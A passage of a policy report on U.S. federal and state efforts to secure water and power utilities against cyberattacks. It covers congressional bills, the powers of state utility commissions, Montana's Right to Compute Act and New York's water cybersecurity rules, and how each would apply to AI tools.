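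The help may also shrink. Hinchman noted at a May 2026 House subcommittee hearing that CISA, EPA's main federal partner on water cybersecurity, faced deep cuts. The administration's 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding for infrastructure assessments and related security work by about 42 percent, and its funding for work with outside partners, including water utilities, by about 65 percent. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, said that EPA was also short of staff, according to Water Online's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Water Sector Cybersecurity* (2026).

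### Standards written by EPA

The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give EPA the explicit power it lacked in 2023. Democratic Senators Adam Schiff of California and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced it on August 7, less than two weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems.

EPA would write baseline cybersecurity standards through a formal rulemaking, together with CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A committee of utilities of different sizes, water associations and security experts would advise it. The standards could vary with a system's size and risk. Inspectors would compare each system's operational technology, and any other technology connected to it, with the standards. They would visit a sample of systems every year, chosen partly by risk. If a utility did not meet the standards, they could make it fix the problem.

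The larger systems would also have to hand over the cybersecurity part of their section 1433 documents during these checks, including a list of planned protections and a schedule for adding them. A utility could then no longer certify a plan that nobody else has read.

EPA would inspect water systems by default. A state could apply to take over if its rules were at least as strict and it had enough qualified staff, and EPA could resume inspections if the state stopped meeting those conditions. In 2023, EPA had required states to do the inspections. Making the role optional removes one of the states' objections and the constitutional problem of ordering states to run a federal programme.

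The standards would apply to drinking-water systems of any size that use OT, so they would cover a town like Braham. Sewage treatment works would have to comply only if they serve more than 10,000 people and have a design flow of at least a million gallons.

Senator Schiff's office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the industry's complaints, citing its tiered standards, the role for utilities in drafting them, and its funding. The bill would authorise $300 million a year for drinking-water systems from 2027 through 2032, and the summary lists another $300 million for wastewater. The bill would also require state and locally owned systems to report cyber incidents. The summary says the existing reporting law exempts them.

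Opponents have several objections, some better than others:

- Small utilities can't cope with more rules. Many already struggle with the ones they have, and the Congressional Research Service asks how new standards would affect them. Tiering would help if EPA kept the bottom tier very short.
- EPA and state inspectors know water, not networks. This was a fair criticism of the 2023 memorandum, and the bill deals with it only partly. States would have to prove their expertise, but EPA wouldn't have to prove its own.
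- A collection of assessments would be a target for hackers. The bill would exempt the documents from federal and state public-records laws and restrict who could see them. That would keep them from journalists and neighbours. It wouldn't necessarily keep them from a foreign intelligence service that broke into a state office.

A less obvious weakness of the bill is that it sets no deadline for the standards themselves, though it would give EPA one year to write the rules for state takeovers and two years to choose measures of the sector's progress. Even with a deadline, CISA did not finish its incident-reporting rule on time.

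The bill would cover some AI without mentioning it by name. An AI assistant linked to the pumps would count as technology connected to OT, so inspectors could check how it was secured. A forecasting tool that emails its results to the operator probably wouldn't count. The bill also wouldn't address bad advice from a tool that nobody had hacked, since it defines resilience as withstanding "a malicious act or suspicious event".

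The bill has yet to draw Republican support. Willson reported in August that the office of Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee handling the bill, hadn't responded to a question about it, and that Schiff might try to attach it to a larger package before the end of the year. On December 4, Targeted News Service carried the announcement of a House version by three Democrats, James Walkinshaw of Virginia and Doris Matsui and Jim Costa of California. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will most likely have to reintroduce theirs.

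### Grants and help without standards

The approach with the broadest support so far avoids new security duties for utilities. S. 4949, the Senate's Water Resources Development Act of 2026, is a large water projects bill that also renews EPA's infrastructure programmes. Capito wrote it with her Democratic counterpart, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. Their committee approved it unanimously in July, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026).

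S. 4949 would open a resilience grant programme to cybersecurity projects, at $25 million a year. It would also create cybersecurity grants for wastewater systems, pay for training, and help utilities join WaterISAC, which warns them about threats. EPA would have three years to report to Congress on the sector's cybersecurity. AWWA has asked Congress for some of the same things, and they seem to face little opposition.

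The case for this approach is that many utilities want to improve but can't. Capito told Willson that they "don't know what to ask for" because cybersecurity is a new kind of problem for them. A 2025 task force of water experts, cited by Hinchman, found that older control equipment often can't work with modern security software, and that small systems may not be able to afford to replace it. For systems that can't, a rule requiring replacement would only produce violations.

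But money isn't the obstacle to every fix. EPA says that many of the solutions are free or cheap, and taking a controller off the open internet is one of them. A grant programme helps only the utilities that apply, and a utility has to know it has a problem before it applies.

Congress often creates these programmes without funding them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has never funded the cybersecurity help that section 1433 authorises for systems of all sizes, or a 2021 programme of grants for advanced technology. It has funded resilience grants since 2023, but only for systems that serve at least 10,000 people. In August 2025, EPA announced just over $9 million of these grants, which cover protection against extreme weather as well as cyberattacks. Congress would also have to vote separately to provide the new sums in S. 4949 and the much larger ones in the Water Cyber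 Shield Act.

The cybersecurity grants in S. 4949 depend on the Senate's negotiators getting them into a final text, because the House has its own bill of the same name. *Senate releases bipartisan water projects bill* (Willson, 2026) reports that the Senate's version covers a broader range of issues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026) deals mainly with levees, harbours and other work of the Army Corps of Engineers. House leaders listed their bill in September for a fast-track vote, which needs a two-thirds majority.

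Some of the newer proposals would have utilities use AI for defence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in September with sponsors from both parties. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes the bill's main provision as a $100 million pilot in which CISA would give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models. The administration has a separate pilot in Texas, where security companies look for weaknesses in water systems and help fix them at no cost to the utility.

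These would help a city whose security team gets more alerts than it can read. The Texas model seems better suited to a small town because it comes with people. A town whose only operator also repairs the water mains has nobody to question the AI model or act on its answers. In CyberScoop, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky call such efforts well intentioned but say they don't address the underlying causes. They want stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Local leaders were meanwhile pressing Congress to act before a worse attack cut off drinking water, according to *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms* (St. George, 2026).

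### Standards written by the industry

Water industry groups support some binding rules. AWWA, which went to court to stop the 2023 memorandum, supports H.R. 2594, a House bill that would create mandatory cybersecurity standards. An independent, nongovernmental organisation would develop and enforce minimum requirements under EPA oversight. In August 2026 AWWA asked Congress to consider the bill along with several grant programmes. AMWA also backs the bill, although it told Water Online's readers in May that it wanted help for utilities "without imposing burdensome new regulations".

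Two Republicans, Rick Crawford of Arkansas and John Duarte of California, introduced an earlier version, H.R. 7922, in the previous Congress. In AWWA's announcement, Crawford called the bill a "more proactive approach" to protecting water from countries such as Russia and China. So at least a few Republicans will accept mandatory standards if EPA doesn't write them.

One proposal is for a water-sector organization to write cybersecurity rules, as NERC does for the high-voltage grid. The appeal is that the rules would come from people who run water plants. They know that an operator may need to log in to a controller from a pickup truck at 3 a.m., and they would write a remote access rule with that in mind. The organization's own members, at least, would also find it harder to accuse it of federal overreach.

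Most water systems aren't connected to each other the way power companies are, and the Congressional Research Service lists this difference as something for Congress to consider.

This weakens the analogy, but it isn't a good argument against national standards. Congress has let EPA set national limits on contaminants in drinking water since 1974, and arsenic in one town's well doesn't flow into the next town's either. Those limits exist so that people don't get unsafe water because of where they live. The same reasoning would apply to a treatment plant that a hacker can control.

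The lack of connections between water systems is a better argument against copying NERC in particular. Industry self-regulation works on the grid partly because one company's mistake can black out another's customers, so a large transmission owner will vote for a rule that binds a careless neighbour. Houston's water department loses nothing when a pump stops in Minnesota. Without that shared danger, the members of a water standards body might vote for whatever the least prepared utility could already manage. Shared contractors and suppliers, which gave several of the July victims similar network set-ups, create some common interest, but a weaker one.

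A town's waterworks is most like a local electric distribution system, which Congress barred NERC from regulating. Supporters of H.R. 2594 are therefore borrowing the grid's model for the kind of small, local owner that the grid's version leaves out. Even with section 1433's threshold, a NERC-style body for water would have to check about 9,400 systems, several times the number of companies NERC oversees. Customers would probably pay for its auditors through their water bills.

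Speed is another concern. FERC ordered NERC's first standard on network monitoring in January 2023, and the standard's requirements phase in until October 2030. A new water organisation would first have to be set up and win EPA's approval. It could move faster if it began with the few steps that almost nobody disputes, such as changing default passwords and keeping controllers off the internet.

EPA would still need clear authority from Congress for its part in this arrangement, as it would under Schiff's bill. The proposals differ on who would write the standards, and the two sides haven't agreed on that. H.R. 7922 died when the last Congress ended. H.R. 2594 was still pending in the House in late August 2026, and it will also expire in January unless it is enacted.

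## What can state utility commissions require, and whom do they miss?

Congress may take years to decide who writes security standards for water systems. State utility commissions can already ask the companies they regulate what their AI does, set security rules for them, and refuse to let them charge customers for a bad purchase. So far they have mostly asked questions. They have no authority over most of the country's water systems, including the city-owned systems attacked in Braham and Plymouth.

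### The powers commissions already have

Pennsylvania's law gives a fair idea of what a commission can do. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Order* (2026) lists the powers behind its new cybersecurity proposal:

- It can write regulations for every public utility doing business in the state.
- It can demand regular or special reports on any subject within its authority, and a copy of anything a company files with a federal agency.
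- Its staff can enter a company's premises and examine equipment and records, including records that somebody else keeps for the company.
- It can hold companies to a general duty to provide adequate, safe and reasonable service.

These powers don't depend on the technology, so a commission could use them to ask for a list of AI tools or test results. The power over records that others keep might even cover the logs an AI supplier keeps for a utility, though the supplier would probably contest that.

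Pennsylvania's commission has stronger legal authority than EPA had in 2023. The state legislature told it to supervise these companies generally, whereas EPA was trying to cover computers under a sanitary inspection. In two rounds of comments, the energy and water companies mostly complained about cost and overlap, but the telephone companies disputed the commission's authority because a separate chapter of state law limits the reports it can demand from them.

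### Who pays for the software

A commission's strongest influence over AI comes through rate cases, the proceedings in which a company asks to change its prices. Suppose an electric company wants an AI system that monitors its transformers and predicts which will fail. It can buy the system for $5 million and run it on its own servers for five years, or subscribe to an equivalent service for $1 million a year.

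If it buys, customers repay the $5 million in equal parts over the five years. They also pay a yearly return on whatever they haven't yet repaid. If the commission allows a return of 8 percent, and leaving out taxes and running costs, the bills look like this:

| Year | Not yet repaid at start of year | Repayment | Return at 8% | Customers pay if the company buys | Customers pay if it subscribes |
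|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0m | $1.0m | $0.40m | $1.40m | $1.0m |
| 2 | $4.0m | $1.0m | $0.32m | $1.32m | $1.0m |
| 3 | $3.0m | $1.0m | $0.24m | $1.24m | $1.0m |
| 4 | $2.0m | $1.0m | $0.16m | $1.16m | $1.0m |
| 5 | $1.0m | $1.0m | $0.08m | $1.08m | $1.0m |
| Total | | $5.0m | $1.20m | $6.20m | $5.0m |

The subscription saves customers $1.2 million, the same amount the company would have earned by buying. Even if the supplier raised its fee to $1.1 million a year, customers would save $700,000 and the company would still have reason to prefer buying.

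Some of the $1.2 million pays interest to lenders, and the rest compensates shareholders for tying up their money. Buying is a better deal for shareholders only when the commission allows a higher return than they would have accepted. Economists call the resulting bias toward owning assets the Averch–Johnson effect, after a 1962 paper.

The bias toward capital spending has a mixed effect on security. A system on the company's own servers is easier to isolate, and the supplier can't replace the model unnoticed. But patching and testing that system are operating expenses that earn no return, so the company has a weaker incentive to maintain the software than to buy it.

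The commission also decides whether the company should recover the money. In a prudence review, it is supposed to judge whether the spending was reasonable given what managers knew, or should have known, at the time. Suppose the AI system misses a fault in year three and a transformer burns out. If the managers had compared several products, tested this one on their own transformers and kept a fallback, the company should recover the full cost even though the system failed. If they had signed after only a sales demonstration, the commission might not let the company recover $2 million of the $5 million. The company would then lose that $2 million and the return on it, about $2.5 million in all.

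That threat can make managers more careful without any AI regulation, but it works badly for a product that keeps changing. A purchase may be prudent in January, but the supplier may replace the model in June. A commission would have to review the company's management of the tool every year, which would require records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. If so, both the company and the commission would struggle to show whether the company had been careful.

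Some technology companies say that commissions have been too quick to refuse. Colman (2026), in *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, gives three examples:

- In 2018, North Carolina refused to let Duke Energy recover the cost of software and sensors that would reduce power losses on its lines.
- In the same year, Hawaii refused to let the state's main electric company recover the cost of software for connecting small local grids to the larger one.
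- In 2020, Illinois declined to let utilities charge customers for cloud computing used to manage renewable energy.

These cases are old, and Colman describes none of them as a dispute over AI or its security. Most of the people complaining sell or promote such products. In a more recent case, the California company PG&E wants $45 million for its programme that uses AI forecasts and cameras to spot wildfire risk. It expects to introduce the technology more slowly because of resistance from state regulators.

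EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an article for power engineers, proposes to remove the bias by classifying an AI system by what it does, regardless of how the supplier delivers it. The company could earn a return on the cost of setting up a system that does the job of grid equipment, even in the cloud. Retraining and monitoring would count as maintenance. That makes sense for set-up work or a contract the company pays for years in advance, because investors' money is tied up. It makes little sense for a yearly fee, because customers would pay a return on money that nobody had invested, as in the example above.

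### Arizona and New York: asking what utilities use

On March 24, 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson of the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) opened a docket, a formal file for collecting evidence, on AI. She asked the state's regulated electric and gas companies and its larger water companies to describe how they use AI, including in planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The commission promised a workshop before the end of the year.

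Priest's *Power play* reports that Márquez Peterson also wrote to the largest utilities that day, asking but not requiring them to describe their current and planned uses of AI, and that she said conference panels on AI in the industry had inspired her. The docket's title refers to delivering energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". The commission mentions security, but it seems mainly interested in encouraging companies to use the technology.

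No report of a workshop or the companies' answers had appeared by early December, although companies can file documents in a docket without press coverage. EEPower calls the docket the first state-level inquiry of its kind but doesn't compare it with other states' work, so the claim is plausible but not established. The docket did come almost six months before New York's audit.

New York's commission went further by ordering companies to file their AI policies and an inventory. King (2026) reports in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* that the companies increasingly use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. A mandatory inventory should be more complete than a voluntary docket, because a company has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing gap. Neither state has yet told companies what an AI tool may or may not do.

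### Pennsylvania: security standards that would cover AI indirectly

Since 2005, Pennsylvania has required utilities to keep a written cybersecurity plan. Each year a company files a form stating that it has one, and the commission can ask to see the plan. The state's consumer advocate complained that the commission is relying on companies' word unless it asks to see the plan. Federal certifications for water systems have much the same weakness.

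On June 18, 2026, the commission voted 5–0 to propose a replacement, according to Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Advances Proposed Cybersecurity Regulations for Pennsylvania Utilities* (2026). Utilities would have to follow the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The largest would also have to evaluate themselves against two more detailed NIST publications, one on security controls in general and one on operational technology. The duties depend mainly on size:

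| Class | Who is in it | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electric, gas, steam, water and sewer utilities with 100,000 or more customers | Evaluate themselves yearly against all three NIST documents, and run seven programmes covering matters such as access, threat detection and recovery |
| 2 | The same kinds of utility with 3,300 to 99,999 customers | Evaluate themselves yearly against the Framework, and run the same seven programmes |
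| 3 | The same kinds of utility with fewer than 3,300 customers | Evaluate themselves yearly against the Framework, look for vulnerabilities, and keep plans for security, incidents and recovery |
| 4 | Transport companies that use computers or store personal data | The same as class 3 |
| 5 | Utilities that use no IT or OT and store no personal data | Certify each year that this is still true |

Pennsylvania's commission borrowed the 3,300 threshold from section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, but would count customers instead of people. A customer is usually a household or business, so a water company with 2,000 customers might serve 5,000 people. This matters less than it would under the federal law, because Pennsylvania would still require its smallest utilities to check their systems and plan for an attack.

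A company would have to call the commission within 72 hours of determining that a serious cyber incident had occurred, or within 24 hours if it involved ransomware. It would also have to tell the state police's intelligence centre within 24 hours in every case, so the police would often hear before the commission. Companies could reuse a federal report if it contained the same information.

The order doesn't mention AI, but several of its requirements would apply to AI tools. Class 1 and 2 utilities would have to review the security of all software before using it, document changes to their systems and tell operators about them, and check their contracts with suppliers. Companies would also have to report serious incidents that began on a supplier's network.

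However, the reporting rule would not cover many AI failures. The commission defines a cyber incident as one that compromises a system "without lawful authority". A supplier that sends out a faulty model update has permission to send it, and a forecast that gradually becomes less accurate involves no intruder. A company might have to report a resulting blackout under the state's older rules on accidents and outages, but those rules don't require it to say whether software was the cause.

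The commission gave several reasons for acting before CISA finishes its national reporting rule. It found "gaps in federal coverage of at least some of the sectors we regulate". CISA had missed its own target dates, and neither the federal law nor CISA's proposal provides for sharing incident reports with state commissions. CISA also wants many reports so that it can spot trends, while the commission wants to know whether people will lose service.

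The companies mostly wanted the commission to keep the yearly form or accept proof that they already follow federal rules. Two electric companies, FirstEnergy and PPL, objected to the more detailed NIST publications. FirstEnergy said the publications offer guidance and aren't complete standards for assessing a company. A group of utilities with fewer than 100,000 customers asked for the class 3 rules. PA Chamber's *PUC Cybersecurity Proposal Prompts Concerns* describes the business lobby's 2023 warnings against duplication and "one-size-fits-all" rules.

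The complaint about duplication is strongest for electric companies whose transmission equipment already falls under the CIP standards, and much weaker for water companies, which have no binding federal standard to duplicate. Pennsylvania-American Water was the only company to support required standards without asking for exceptions. The commission responded to the others by offering waivers to companies that can show a reasonable level of security by other means. Columbia, a gas company, opposed waivers because it doubted the commission's staff had the expertise to police many different frameworks.

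### Virginia: a gap without a request for new powers

In 2025 Virginia's legislature told its commission to convene a work group on the cybersecurity of electric service. The group met online once, on July 7. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) followed in November.

The discussion was mostly about data centers, and AI appears in the report only in connection with them, not as a tool that utilities use. In February 2025 a tree hit a transmission line and about 1,800 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid at once, more than in the July 2024 event that FERC later cited. After the data centers adjusted their settings, a fault on the same line in June caused about 1,300 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power, but it returned to the grid within 90 seconds. Dominion and its customers made that improvement by cooperating,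 without a new rule.

The commission's staff found a "gap in regulatory coverage" for cybersecurity in local distribution, which NERC doesn't regulate. Dominion told the group that its distribution grid is less regulated and that it would like to see more of the protections on its customers' side of the connection. The staff recommended that utilities write plans for emergencies at large customers that could endanger service to others, and report yearly on how well the plans work. They suggested using the cybersecurity meetings they already hold with each utility at least once a year.

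The staff didn't ask the legislature for new powers. In a separate proceeding that July, they had recommended that each utility adopt minimum cybersecurity standards for small generators and batteries, based on national guidelines, with testing and audits. The report doesn't bind anyone. Virginia seems to have lacked rules more than the authority to make them.

The private meetings are still a sensible place to raise AI. Without a rulemaking, the staff could ask each utility which AI tools can reach its distribution controls. A company might be more candid there than in a public filing, though customers would never learn what it said.

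### Most water customers are outside commission authority

Commissions cover most electricity customers but only a small share of water customers. The federal Energy Information Administration found that investor-owned companies served 72 percent of electricity customers in 2017, public power systems about 15 percent, and cooperatives about 13 percent. Most commissions have little or no power over public power systems, and many states also leave cooperatives to their own boards. About 15 to 28 percent of electricity customers are therefore outside commission rate regulation, and the share is probably closer to 28 percent.

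Unlike most electricity customers, most water customers are served by publicly owned systems. Long-standing federal estimates put the share at 85 to 90 percent of the people on community water systems. Of roughly 324 million people, that leaves perhaps 30 to 50 million with a private supplier that a commission might regulate. Commissions' authority varies by state. Wisconsin's regulates municipal water and electric utilities, Virginia's oversees electric cooperatives, and Minnesota's doesn't regulate water companies.

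This leaves some odd holes in the state proceedings:

- Arizona's commission doesn't set rates for Salt River Project, the public power utility with the AI wildfire cameras. One of the best-documented users of AI in the state is therefore not among the companies it asked.
- New York's audit covers private water companies but not New York City's water system, the largest in the country.
- Pennsylvania's commission cited the November 2023 hack of the water system in Aliquippa as a reason to reconsider its rules. Aliquippa's system belongs to a municipal authority, which the commission doesn't regulate, so the new rules wouldn't have applied to it.

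A commission can't extend its own authority to city systems, so the legislature would have to do that or give the job to another agency, such as the one that inspects drinking water. Many cities would object that their voters already oversee the waterworks. That is a reasonable argument about prices, which voters see on every bill, but few voters could tell whether a pump controller has a password.

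### Few specialists, secret evidence and rising bills

Commission staff are mainly accountants, engineers, economists and lawyers, and many need to learn the basics of cybersecurity. NARUC's *Cybersecurity Training for State Regulatory Commissions* (2026), the programme for a three-day course in Austin in September, lists knowledge of IT and OT among its aims and includes a quiz on jargon. It allots 45 minutes each to AI safeguards and auditing. The Energy Department paid for at least part of the course, so states rely partly on federal funding to build this skill. Pennsylvania is better placed than many states because it has an office for cybersecurity compliance.

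Secrecy is harder to solve with training. Rate cases are mostly public so that customers and their advocates can challenge a company's proposed spending, but a company asking for money to protect its control room would rather not publish the room's weaknesses. Pennsylvania would treat even the yearly certificates as confidential, and several companies want the commission's staff to read security documents only at company offices, so that the commission never holds a collection worth stealing.

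These precautions make sense, but they also make a company's claims harder to test. An advocate who can't see the evidence can't easily show that a $5 million AI system is unnecessary. EEPower suggests that regulators need to know what an AI system does, what it may decide by itself, how well it has performed and what records it leaves, but they don't need to know how the supplier built it. That would protect trade secrets without hiding the facts most relevant to a prudence review, and it would be a good template for New York's inventory.

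Ann Rendahl, a Washington state commissioner and NARUC's president, told Colman that regulators want to get the most out of the grid but have to ask "how much can customers bear at the moment". Electricity prices have risen faster than inflation in many states. Consumer advocates worry that companies will use AI as an excuse to "goldplate the system", and the transformer software example shows why companies might be tempted. A commission that cuts the whole request can also cut the parts that make the software safe to use, such as testing and training. It could avoid this by requiring companies to list those costs separately.

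### Are commissions faster than federal regulators?

EEPower argues that FERC and NERC wait for consensus, while state commissions move faster and can set a pattern for others. The evidence supports this for gathering information but not for making rules. Arizona opened its docket at a single commissioner's request, and New York could order an inventory under powers it already had. However, Pennsylvania required cybersecurity plans in 2005, almost three years before FERC approved the first CIP standards.

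But Pennsylvania then left that rule largely unchanged for two decades. It began the current review in November 2022, two months before FERC ordered the standard on monitoring inside grid networks, and proposed its own rule a year after FERC approved that standard. On August 26, 2026, the state Attorney General's office paused the clock on the proposal, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Rulemaking to Review Cyber Security Self Certification Requirements* (2026). Companies have 135 days to comment and reply once the state publishes the proposal, so that stage would have run into January 2027 even if the state had published it the following week. Further state reviews follow.

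Some of the delay was deliberate, since the commission asked companies for comments twice before proposing anything. The companies also had a fair reason to want it to wait for CISA, even if the wait became very long. A commission with fewer objections to answer could go faster.

Pennsylvania's proposal includes a good way to keep a finished rule up to date. When NIST revises one of the named documents, the new version would bind utilities after 120 days unless the commission blocked it. If NIST added safeguards for AI agents to those documents, Pennsylvania could require them without another rulemaking.

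## What have state legislatures required?

State legislatures can give orders to city-owned utilities, which most commissions can't do, and they can fund what they order. Several have used that power to improve ordinary cybersecurity, mostly in water systems, but legislatures have required very little on AI in utilities. Montana has the most direct law, which requires an operator to write a policy but doesn't require anyone to read it.

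### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Act on April 16, 2025. Its main purpose is to limit regulation. State and local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. MultiState, a company that tracks state bills, notes in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) that courts apply the same test to limits on free speech and that governments find it very hard to meet.

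The Act also contains one duty for infrastructure, which Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) sets out in two sentences. When a "critical" AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility, even partly, the organisation using it "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable. It must also consider NIST's framework for managing AI risk, an international standard or some other recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. (The Act calls the international standard ISO/IEC 4200. The real one is 42001.)

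The duty covers facilities listed in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), including power plants, substations, water and wastewater treatment plants, pump stations and gas distribution equipment. The list also includes local power lines, which Congress kept out of the CIP standards. The Act applies to any "individual, company, or other organization" that uses AI, which presumably includes a city.

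The infrastructure section of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would not cover most utilities because of how the Act defines critical AI. The system must make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one, but the Act never defines that phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses it for decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, and Montana's list of exceptions closely resembles Colorado's. A court that adopted Colorado's meaning would conclude that opening a valve doesn't count. That would be a strange reading of a section about infrastructure, and a judge might well reject it, but a reluctant operator could argue for it.

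The exceptions leave out a lot of the software that utilities use:

- Tools that do a preparatory task before an assessment are exempt, which might cover a demand forecast.
- Cybersecurity, networking and database software is exempt.
- Tools that converse in ordinary language and make recommendations are exempt if an acceptable use policy bars unlawful content. Nearly every commercial chatbot has such a policy, so an assistant that drafts switching steps for control-room staff would probably be exempt too.

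That leaves mainly software that sends commands itself, such as a program that sets pump speeds overnight. Even for that software, the Act names no agency to enforce the duty and sets no penalty or deadline. The operator doesn't have to file or update the policy. Read literally, the clause on federal plans doesn't even require the federal plan to mention AI, so a water system might rely on its section 1433 emergency plan. The duty would probably matter most in a lawsuit after an accident, when a missing policy could help show negligence.

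The original bill considered by the Montana Legislature (2025) was much stronger. It would have required operators to review and test their policies every year, and each policy to include a fallback so that the facility could keep running without the AI. Operators would also have had to be able to return the facility from AI to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed all of these requirements. The fallback was the most valuable of them; Colonial Pipeline lacked one for its office network in 2021.

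Some of the law's supporters seem to have missed the change. In *Right to Compute moves forward in other states* (2026), the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, still credits Montana with requiring a shutdown mechanism and a yearly review. Barkley and Chinault write in *Right to Compute Explained* that the law pairs freedom to compute with safeguards, which they suggest include human oversight. The enacted text requires neither a shutdown mechanism nor human oversight, so legislators elsewhere who rely on these summaries could copy a much weaker law than they expect.

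The Act could also make later rules harder to write. If a Montana agency wanted private utilities to test their AI pump controls, it would have to show that the rule was necessary and no broader than needed. It would probably succeed, since preventing contaminated water is a very compelling public interest. But the agency would need lawyers and time, and the only infrastructure rule the Act gives as an example of a compelling interest is the risk policy.

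### What happened to the copies

Ohio's HB 392 is the closest copy of Montana's law and in some ways improves on it. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, an operator's policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, while Montana's only has to consider one. The operator would need the policy before deployment or within a reasonable time afterwards. The bill also drops the phrase "consequential decision" and exempts AI that can only do preparatory work or carry out decisions a person has already made, so it would cover a system that adjusts the chlorine dose by itself. Like Montana's law, it names no enforcer or penalty and gives the wrong number for the international standard.

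An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of the state's Right to Compute Act on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would also require a written policy. That bill went to a House committee in January 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) showed no further progress in June.

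Other states have taken up only the limits on regulation. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative legislators and businesses. It omits the duty to write a policy but still lists "ensuring" that infrastructure operators develop one among the compelling public interests. New Hampshire's HB 1124 does the same. The state's House passed it on March 11, 2026, but the bill was sent to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that an Idaho bill had failed in committee and that South Dakota legislators were considering one. Arizona enacted a related law in 2025, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*. It stops cities and counties from regulating computing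 in people's homes and does not cover utilities.

### California's studies and the laws on AI developers

California's SB 896, enacted in 2024, requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. It places no requirements on utilities. SB 833, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required people to monitor AI in real time and approve its actions in advance. It was aimed at infrastructure run by state agencies, so it would probably have covered the state's own canals but not Los Angeles's waterworks. It did not become law that year. Advance approval makes sense for a canal gate, which moves slowly, but not for a battery that must respond to the grid in a fraction of a second.

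California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, apply to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that California's law addresses harms involving 50 or more deaths, New York's addresses harms involving 100 or more, and both address harms involving $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days under California's law, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, and within 72 hours under New York's. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

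Unlike Montana's law, these laws set penalties and name enforcers. But both address far greater harm than a faulty model update stopping one town's pumps would cause, and many suppliers of control systems don't develop advanced models. The Trump administration is also trying to block such state AI laws.

### Cybersecurity laws for water and power

States have done more about cyberattacks. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that in recent years attacks have forced dozens of water utilities to take systems offline, work manually, or suspend billing. In June 2023, an attack flooded a Utah city's water system network with traffic, and staff had to run the system by hand for about three weeks, according to KSL's *Is our water safe?* (2026). Water kept flowing, but the city needed 18 months and about $360,000 to recover.

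New York has adopted some of the most detailed rules, and Copeland, Spencer and Ryan (2026), in *New York’s New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*, summarise them. They are agency regulations, written under powers that the legislature had already granted. For drinking water, the health department's rules cover community systems that serve more than 3,300 people:

- Systems must report cyber incidents within 24 hours of discovery, and newly identified weaknesses within 48 hours.
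- They must begin or complete a fix for each weakness within 120 days.
- They must review their vulnerabilities at least once a year and keep an incident response plan.
- Systems serving more than 50,000 people must also monitor their networks and put a qualified person in charge of cybersecurity, who reports to the governing board every year.

Operators already have to meet the reporting and training rules, and the rest apply from January 1, 2027. The phrase "begin or complete" weakens the requirement because a utility that orders a replacement controller on day 119 has presumably begun, while an AI-assisted break-in can take only hours.

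The environment department's wastewater rules cover smaller systems. Every publicly owned treatment works must have written controls on passwords and logins, and must either separate its operational technology (OT) from its office IT or secure the connections between them. Most of these duties take effect on March 11, 2027, and the first yearly certifications are due on March 28. Only the network monitoring rule has a size threshold, a design flow of 10 million gallons a day. So a village of 2,000 could have to secure the controls at its sewage plant but not at its drinking-water well, which is the reverse of the federal pattern.

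New York's utility commission has separate rules for the companies it regulates, so a private water company could have to report the same attack to the health department within 24 hours and to the commission's staff within 72 hours. The commission's rules also require yearly outside audits. They take effect June 1, 2027, and companies then have 180 days to comply.

New Jersey uses a lower size threshold for drinking water. Its Water Quality Accountability Act, passed in 2017 and strengthened in 2021, covers systems with more than 500 service connections. These systems must maintain a cybersecurity programme and report incidents to the state's cybersecurity center. A town the size of Braham, Minnesota, probably has enough connections to be covered.

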